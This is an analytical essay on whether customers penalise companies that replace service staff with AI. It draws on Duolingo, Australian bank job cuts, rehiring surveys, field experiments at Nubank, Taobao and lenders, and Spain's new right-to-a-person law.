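Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, is the clearest example of customers acting on disapproval. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo saying the company would become "AI-first". On social media, users called for a boycott.

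Von Ahn, the chief executive, soon backed down, at least in words. In a second post, quoted in *Luis von Ahn on LinkedIn* (Willison, 2025), he denied seeing AI as a replacement for what employees do and said that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. The company also says it has never laid off full-time employees, according to *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'* (Coacci, 2025), which leaves open what happened to contractors. But users were reacting to a plan rather than known dismissals, and they had no phone bot to deal with, so poor customer service can't explain their anger, although some may have expected worse lessons.

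Duolingo seems to have lost some users because of the anger. In the second quarter of 2025, it had 40% more daily users than a year earlier, which was at the low end of what the company had expected. Von Ahn told investors that growth was at the low end "because I said some stuff about AI", Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported. He had little reason to invent a mistake of his own, though he may have found it easier to blame his remarks than the product.

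Growth fell from 60% to 40% in a year, but the memo can't account for the whole drop, because the company had already expected most of it. Percentages also make the slowdown look worse than it was. The table combines figures from CX Dive, Reuters and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). The last column is calculated from the growth rates and totals.

| Quarter | Growth in daily users over a year | Daily users gained over that year |
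|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 60% | About 13 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 (just after the memo) | 40% | About 14 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% | About 12 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 23% | About 11 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 29% | About 15 million |

Duolingo gained slightly more daily users in the year to the boycott than in the year before. Most of the later year had passed before the memo came out, so a short-lived loss might not show in the figure. Duolingo (2025) reports that subscription revenue rose by 46% in the quarter of the boycott, so paying customers don't seem to have left in large numbers.

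Growth was weakest in the first quarter of 2026, at below 23%. By then the memo was most of a year old, and probably few people were still thinking about it. The company gave a different explanation for the weak growth. TribLive reported that in February 2026 the company said it would pull back on paywalls to attract more users, even though this would hurt its short-term results. Its shares fell by more than 17%. By the summer, according to Sriram, von Ahn was crediting product improvements, better retention and marketing for steadier user growth. Growth rose further in the third quarter.

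Duolingo reversed its message about AI within weeks and its approach to charging within a year. The change in charging fits the recovery better. It also slowed revenue growth, from 35% at the end of 2025 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2026. The memo probably lost Duolingo a modest number of users for a few months.

### Job cuts at Australian banks

Staff rather than customers forced the best-known reversal of AI job cuts in banking. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. Staff said their workloads were rising, and their union took the case to a workplace tribunal, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

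The bank withdrew the cuts in August, days before another hearing on the dispute. It apologised and let the staff keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Information Age reported that the union called the reversal a "major win" and credited weeks of pressure from workers.

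The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts, because it works out to about 44 calls for each of the 45 jobs, or nine per working day. Unless each call took most of an hour, the bot had not removed enough work to replace 45 full-time staff.

None of these reports mentions customers closing their accounts. Customers may well have waited longer because staff were overloaded, but the bank reversed the cuts too soon for this to show up in its customer numbers. The bank continued to automate. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank was extending an AI agent that directs customers to the right support. That September it cut more jobs, this time among technology staff, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026).

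National Australia Bank offers a larger test. It is cutting 2,500 staff, most of them before Christmas, according to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026), but it is too early to know whether customers will leave. Disapproval has already reached the banks through parliament, where an inquiry in November called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks over thousands of job cuts due to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

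Moving a mortgage or a salary account is a nuisance, so angry customers may stay with their bank. They can also vote, which takes less effort than changing banks. If the banks lose customers, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because the inquiry also covers jobs moved abroad, and people tend to resent offshoring more than automation.

These companies are atypical because they all made the news, so far more of their customers than usual had a chance to hear about the AI.

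### Why companies rehire

Surveys of employers suggest that companies rehire for more mundane reasons than a customer revolt, though commentators sometimes treat rehiring as proof of one. The outplacement firm Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals whose organisations had made layoffs in the past year. Among organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, about 68% had already refilled at least a quarter of the roles, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Just over half had started rehiring within six months.

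More than half of respondents said that AI had needed more human insight than they expected. About a third had lost critical skills, more than a quarter found that the remaining staff couldn't fill the gaps, and over 20% said that the AI tools had underperformed. HRD's account doesn't mention lost customers among the reasons. Customer complaints could still have played a part, since managers may learn from customers that a tool has underperformed. Those complaints would be about quality, though, and nothing in the answers suggests that customers objected to the layoffs themselves.

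Careerminds' 68% is much higher than the 7% of service leaders who told Gartner they had rehired people. But only 21% of Gartner's respondents had cut agents because of AI, so most had nobody to rehire. If all the rehiring took place among that 21%, about a third of them rehired. Careerminds also covered every kind of job, not just customer service.

Three in ten employers surveyed by the recruitment firm Robert Half had removed positions after adopting AI and later restored them, Colacurcio (2026) notes in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*. Colacurcio, who runs the software company Syndio, describes a rehiring there that had nothing to do with customers. In May 2026, Syndio cut some roles and gave other employees more responsibility and a sales quota. Several employees it wanted to keep resigned within months. A labour economist it had dismissed applied for a newly opened role and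 came back in August.

The number of companies that have rehired staff therefore mainly reflects how many misjudged the work, and is weak evidence of how much customers penalize companies for replacing staff with AI.

### How many customers would have to leave?

Whether lost business outweighs the saving depends on how much each customer is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has one million customers, makes a margin of $40 a year on each, and saves $4 million a year by replacing staff with AI. It loses $400,000 a year for every 1% of customers who leave, so losing 10% would cancel the saving.

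| Share of customers who leave | Margin lost per year | What remains of the $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (the earlier invented example of how few might switch) | $0.52 million | $3.48 million |
| 8.7% (the same as the estimated fall in car sales) | $3.48 million | $0.52 million |
| 10% | $4 million | Nothing |
| 53% (everyone who told Gartner they would consider switching) | $21.2 million | A loss of $17.2 million |

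The company at least breaks even on automation if no more than about one in five of the 53% actually leave, or roughly 10% of its customers. If all of them left, it would lose far more than it saved. Neither Klarna's results nor Duolingo's show a loss of customers close to 10%, but both companies were growing for other reasons, which could hide a smaller loss.

The company could afford a short period of customer anger. If customers bought 18% less for seven weeks, to match the dip in brand strength, and then returned to normal, the company would lose about 2.4% of its annual margin, or just under $1 million.

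The more each customer is worth, the fewer have to leave to cancel out the saving. If each were worth $200 a year instead of $40, losing 2% of them would be enough. An insurer or a bank should therefore worry more than a free app about the same percentage of departures, even if its customers find it harder to leave.

Slow losses are easier to miss. Suppose an extra 3% of the remaining $40 customers leave each year and none come back. In the first year the company is still $2.8 million better off, and its managers may conclude that customers don't mind. By the fourth year about 11.5% have gone, and the lost margin exceeds the annual saving. The same can happen if few customers leave but new sign-ups fall, which is roughly what von Ahn described at Duolingo. The number of departing customers would then look normal, so the company would have to compare its growth with that of similar companies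 that kept their staff to detect the loss.

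## Does the penalty last once the AI is shown to work well?

The company in the last example keeps losing 3% of its customers a year because customers never get used to its AI. If they stopped minding once the AI was shown to work well, the losses would stop.

Whether the penalty lasts depends on why customers object to the AI. Performance-based objections fade if the AI does the job better or more cheaply. For example, a customer might hate a phone company's bot because it mishears account numbers. Principle-based objections remain however well the AI performs, such as the belief that no widow should have to close her husband's account by talking to a machine.

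### Which jobs would people give to AI?

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to tell these objections apart in a working paper, *Performance or Principle* (2025). *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes their method. Each of 2,357 American adults read official descriptions of ten occupations, drawn at random from 940. For each occupation, they said whether AI should help workers with the core tasks and whether it should do those tasks entirely. They answered first for today's AI, then for an imagined AI that outperforms people at a much lower cost.

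With today's AI, most people supported full automation in 30.0% of occupations. With the better and cheaper AI, that rose to 58.3%. These are shares of occupations, not of people, so an occupation where support rose from 48% to 52% would count as newly accepted. Fairly small changes of opinion could therefore produce much of the increase.

Friis and Riley measured moral objection separately. People rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". The researchers averaged the answers for each occupation and called automating it morally repugnant only if the whole margin of error around the average was above 4, the midpoint of the scale. They called it permissible only if the whole margin was below 4.

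About 12% of occupations were off limits by this test. They include clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Harvard Business School article.

Even the superior AI failed to win majority support in 42% of occupations, so at least 30% of occupations lacked that support without being off limits. These other jobs include bakers and nuclear reactor operators. Some participants may not have believed that an AI could perform as well as they were asked to imagine, which is harder to believe of a reactor operator than of a cashier.

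Among the published examples, the jobs closest to customer service are clerks and cashiers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists clerks among the jobs people find it morally acceptable to automate. For cashiers, people already accept more automation than AI can deliver. Much of a call handler's work, such as changing an address or booking a return, resembles a clerk's. But call handlers also calm people down, and emotional labour is one of the features shared by the jobs people consider off-limits to AI.

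Customers may therefore accept a bot for some calls but object to it for others. Downes and her co-authors found a similar distinction when they asked academics and communications professionals how they used generative AI. One academic was happy to use it for the key points of a lecture, but not for the whole lecture.

The position of any single occupation is also uncertain, because only about 25 people rated each one. If half supported automation, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The overall increase from 30% to 58% is more reliable, since the same people answered both questions. However, they were asked about today's AI and then about a much better one, so they could have guessed that their answers were supposed to change.

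### Accepting automation is not approving of the company

Friis and Riley's survey asked about occupations, not employers, so it gives little direct evidence about the replacement effect. Someone can agree that AI should do a cashier's work and still think badly of a supermarket that dismisses its cashiers.

Participants also had to imagine an AI that was both better and cheaper, without being told who would get the savings. A customer who assumes the company will keep the money may see the change as cost-cutting even if the service is excellent. According to SUFE, Riley himself warns that people may be less comfortable when automation "actually starts happening", and that companies could alienate customers who value a human presence.

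Some people also seem to object to AI in general. *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes research by de Mello and colleagues, who found moral objections that held regardless of the consequences. People who objected to AI in one area, such as art, tended to object to it in others, such as chatbots and legal tools. A one-standard-deviation increase in moral objection predicted a 42% drop in people's actual use of AI, even where it would have benefited them.

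Whether people object on principle therefore depends on the person as well as the job. Even if most people would let AI replace cashiers, a shop may have some customers who would object however well the AI worked. But the 42% figure measures people's own use of AI, and someone who refuses to use ChatGPT may still keep a phone contract with a company whose bot answers the calls.

### What real customers thought of better bots

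Many voice bots still don't work well enough for customers to get used to good service from them. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (September 2026), the leading voice agent, Grok Voice, completed 44.7% of a hard set of simulated calls. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live completed 40.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Customers have noticed when companies have improved their bots. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report on five text-based agents at Nubank, a digital bank where they worked. They used a net promoter score, which is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend the service minus the percentage who probably wouldn't. Nubank surveyed customers right after each contact.

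| What the AI helped with | Change from the earlier system, in points | Difference from expert staff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a card | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Explaining products | +12.3 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 |
| Overdue debts | +40 | −23.6 |

Such gains come from letting the bot do more, as the card delivery agent shows. Its first version could only look up general information or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could track the card and send a replacement. Much of the apparent dislike of the bot was evidently a reaction to how little it could do.

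The figures in the third column, unlike those in the second, did not come from randomised tests. Nubank's staff took over when the AI had low confidence or failed, so they probably dealt with harder problems and more irritated customers. Staff might outperform the AI by more than the table shows if both handled the same cases. The gap was largest for overdue debts, perhaps because customers want sympathy, but those conversations also involve the most complicated calculations.

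A field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba suggests that customers may mark down AI even when it solves their problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The company randomly chose 302 service workers to supervise an AI that answered some of their standard queries, while 345 others answered everything themselves. On queries suited to AI, the group with AI received customer ratings 0.41 points lower out of 5.

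A worker had to step in when some of those chats went wrong, but the AI finished 3,874 by itself. Wang and colleagues matched each of these with a similar chat handled by a person. Customers served by the AI were no more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem within a week, and their chats took about half as long. (The paper reports 64.6% less time, but that is a logarithmic figure mistaken for a percentage. The correct reduction is about 48%.) Yet these customers rated the service 0.86 points lower.

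The matching was not random, so the two sets of chats may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. But this group left out customers who were so visibly frustrated that a worker stepped in, which should have raised the AI's rating. The low rating is therefore hard to attribute to the selection.

It is less certain that the AI solved as many problems. Some customers who don't come back have given up rather than had their problem solved, and in a separate hourly analysis, repeat contacts on all the queries suited to AI rose significantly. Customers also rated only about one chat in six.

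Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated. If so, a model that communicates more naturally could remove much of the penalty. The experiment did not vary whether customers knew they were talking to an AI, so it can't show how much of the 0.86-point penalty came from that knowledge. It also measured customers' opinions of the chat, not their opinions of Alibaba or whether they bought less afterwards.

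*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared a sales bot that introduced itself as an AI with the existing chat staff on 20 websites. Of the visitors who started a conversation, 11.26% bought, booked or became a promising sales lead with the bot, compared with 11.20% with staff. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 with the bot and 4.43 with staff.

The paper is not reliable enough to settle whether the label effect can disappear, though this result would otherwise be strong evidence that it can. Its only author founded the company that sells the bot. Its plan gives the largest acceptable shortfall against staff as 10%, but its results give it as 7%. It also counts refunds up to 30 October, although it was online before then. Visitors saw who was offering help before choosing whether to start a conversation, so those who most disliked AI could have ignored the bot.

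### Debt collection and a penalty that lasted a year

The longest follow-up is in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied a Chinese online lender that phones borrowers who miss a payment. These customers had little wish to hear from the company. In the test, a random half of the borrowers got calls from an AI for the first four days and from people after that. The other half got calls only from people.

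By the fifth day after the missed payment, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

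When the first caller was a person instead, but was inexperienced or called at the weekend, most of the shortfall disappeared within a few days. Choi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI may do damage that later human contact can't undo.

Another explanation is that borrowers learned how seriously the lender takes late payments. If only a machine calls for four days, a late payment may seem less serious, and a borrower could pay late the next month without feeling any resentment.

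The AI was also bad at the job. It spoke from a script in a voice people easily recognised as synthetic, and its calls were 31 seconds shorter on average than a person's. The experiment therefore shows that a poor first impression can last, but not that customers would stay negative about an AI that worked well.

A better or better-disguised AI can collect more from late borrowers than staff do. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two field experiments in which borrowers did not know the caller was an AI. The AI collected 49% to 94% more than staff when it was friendly to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. With the wrong tone, it did worse than staff because it stuck to its instructions.

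Collecting more money is little evidence that customers are happier, particularly if a stern voice collected it. But some borrowers, like the pharmacy customers with an embarrassing prescription, may prefer a machine because they feel less judged. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study that used scripted calls in 11 European countries and found that people felt less judged by an AI voice.

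### The tenth good conversation

None of these experiments followed customers through a series of good conversations with the same company's bot. Choi and colleagues followed borrowers for a year, but those borrowers had started with a few days of bad calls. Nubank compared versions of its agents, not the same customer's earlier and later chats. In Luo's sales calls, people with more experience of AI reacted less badly to learning that the caller was a bot, which suggests the penalty may fade with experience. But that experience wasn't randomly assigned, so these people may have liked technology to begin with.

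The penalty could fade or persist, depending on why customers object. Suppose labeling a bot as AI lowers its rating by half a point at first, and each good conversation removes a fifth of the remaining penalty. After nine good conversations, the penalty would be 0.5 × 0.8⁹, or less than 0.07 points. If customers object on principle, it would still be 0.5 points.

However, few customers may get that far. If a bot solves 80% of problems, and each attempt is independent, only about 11% of customers will have ten successes in a row. At 95%, about 60% will. A company can't expect customers to get used to good service if most of them regularly get bad service.

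A company could test this by randomly assigning new customers to a bot or to staff for a year. If the law and an ethics board allowed it, a third group would get the same bot under a human name, so that researchers could separate the effect of the AI label from the difference in quality between the bot and staff. The researchers would record ratings of both the company and the conversation, as well as complaints, purchases and how many customers left.

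The researchers would have to include everyone who started, not just those who reached a tenth conversation. People who hate the bot would leave or avoid it, so the average rating among the remaining users would rise even if nobody changed their mind.

Such a study would be large but feasible. Ratings at Taobao had a standard deviation of 1.77 points, so researchers would need about 5,000 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. If one customer in six leaves a rating, each group would need about 30,000 customers who are still using the service after ten conversations. Taobao handles up to a million chats a day during big promotions. A food delivery app might suit the study better than an insurer, because few people contact their insurer ten times in a year.

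### What helps besides a better bot

A discount or clearly better service made up for the penalty in Castelo's experiments. Companies can also let customers reach a person, which most respondents to Gartner's 2026 survey called essential. The Taobao experiment suggests that the timing of the handover matters. The table compares chats that a worker took over from the AI with similar chats that a worker handled from the start.

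| Why the worker took over | Repeat contacts, in percentage points | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software found a problem the AI couldn't solve | +0.4 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| The worker decided to step in | −3.2 (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| Software noticed that the customer was upset | +6.0 | −0.93 |

When a worker took over because of a technical problem, customers were about as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout, though the chat took about 21% longer. When the software handed over only after the customer was upset, the worker could no longer undo the drop in satisfaction. Workers also seemed to try less hard in those chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical problem, and were less active in looking for a solution.

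The last row exaggerates the harm because it covers only customers who were already upset, while the comparison chats include contented ones. Some of the upset customers would have been angry even if a person had served them. The first row is better evidence that a handover can work. But the software or the worker decided when to switch, so the experiment did not test letting customers ask for a person.

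After a handover from a chatbot, customers also need to notice that they have reached a person. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment with 138 service agents and over 250,000 conversations, in which AI suggested replies to some agents. Customers who had come from a failed chatbot suspected another bot when the agent answered very quickly. Slower replies improved the mood of these conversations. Customers apparently responded worse to the human agents because they mistook them for machines.

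In general, though, the suggestions improved service. Agents replied 22% faster, and their messages showed more empathy and contained more information. The mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription improved noticeably. It hardly improved among customers with repeat complaints, since politer messages don't fix repeated delivery problems. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes similar results from another company, where AI raised support agents' productivity by 15% and improved customers' mood.

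These experiments show that augmentation can improve service, but they don't show that using the word "augmentation" improves a company's image. Friis and Riley's participants overwhelmingly approved of AI that helps workers, and SUFE puts support for this use of current AI at 94%. But in McLeay's airline experiment, a robot that only helped staff lowered the company's ethical rating almost as much as one that replaced them. A company that talks about helping its staff while dismissing them also risks looking dishonest.

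Some evidence suggests that people respond better when staff take an active part in the AI's work. Workers at Taobao kept ratings up by taking over technical problems early, and applicants in one of Yalcin's studies responded better when a human did more than monitor the algorithm.

Moving staff to other work can help customers even if they never hear about it. At Taobao, the workers with AI had more attention for the queries it couldn't handle, and ratings of those chats rose by 0.09 points. Ratings fell by 0.41 points for chats about queries suited to AI, but there were 16 times as many of the chats AI couldn't handle, and the average rating across all chats did not change significantly.

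If both effects stayed the same size, the losses would outweigh the gains once AI was responsible for more than about 18% of chats. In practice, the gain might grow as AI freed more of the workers' time, or vanish if the company used the time saved to cut staff. Taobao's customers did not learn what had happened to the workers, so the experiment measures a gain in quality, not whether customers would forgive a company for automating jobs if it found the staff other work.

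### A legal right to a person

Spain's customer service law, Act 10/2025, requires many companies to give customers access to a person. It came into force on 28 December 2025, according to CAEB's *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026). Most of the companies it covers have until 27 December 2026 to comply, according to Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026).

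The law covers companies of any size that provide basic services, such as energy, water, transport, post and telecoms. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Financial companies are covered too, but their own sector's rules take precedence.

Companies may not use an answering machine or similar device as their only form of customer service. Customers who ask for a person on the phone must get one, generally within three minutes in 95% of cases. If that person doesn't satisfy them, they can ask for a supervisor. The service must be free, so a company can't charge extra for human help with complaints.

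The preamble to *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) expressly allows AI in customer service, provided that customers who want personal attention can get it from trained people. The law doesn't protect existing jobs, so a company could dismiss most of its call handlers and still comply, as long as the rest answered quickly enough.

The law therefore addresses customers' main worry in Gartner's 2023 survey, which was losing access to a person, but it does not address lost jobs. It also limits how much a company can save. If many customers ask for a person, the company must employ enough people to answer them within three minutes, however good its bot is.

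Researchers could use the deadline to test the remedy on real customers. They could compare how satisfied an airline's Spanish and Portuguese customers are, and how many leave for good, before and after the airline complies, provided it changes its service only in Spain. If the Spanish figures improve and the bot stays the same, easier access to a person would be the likely reason.
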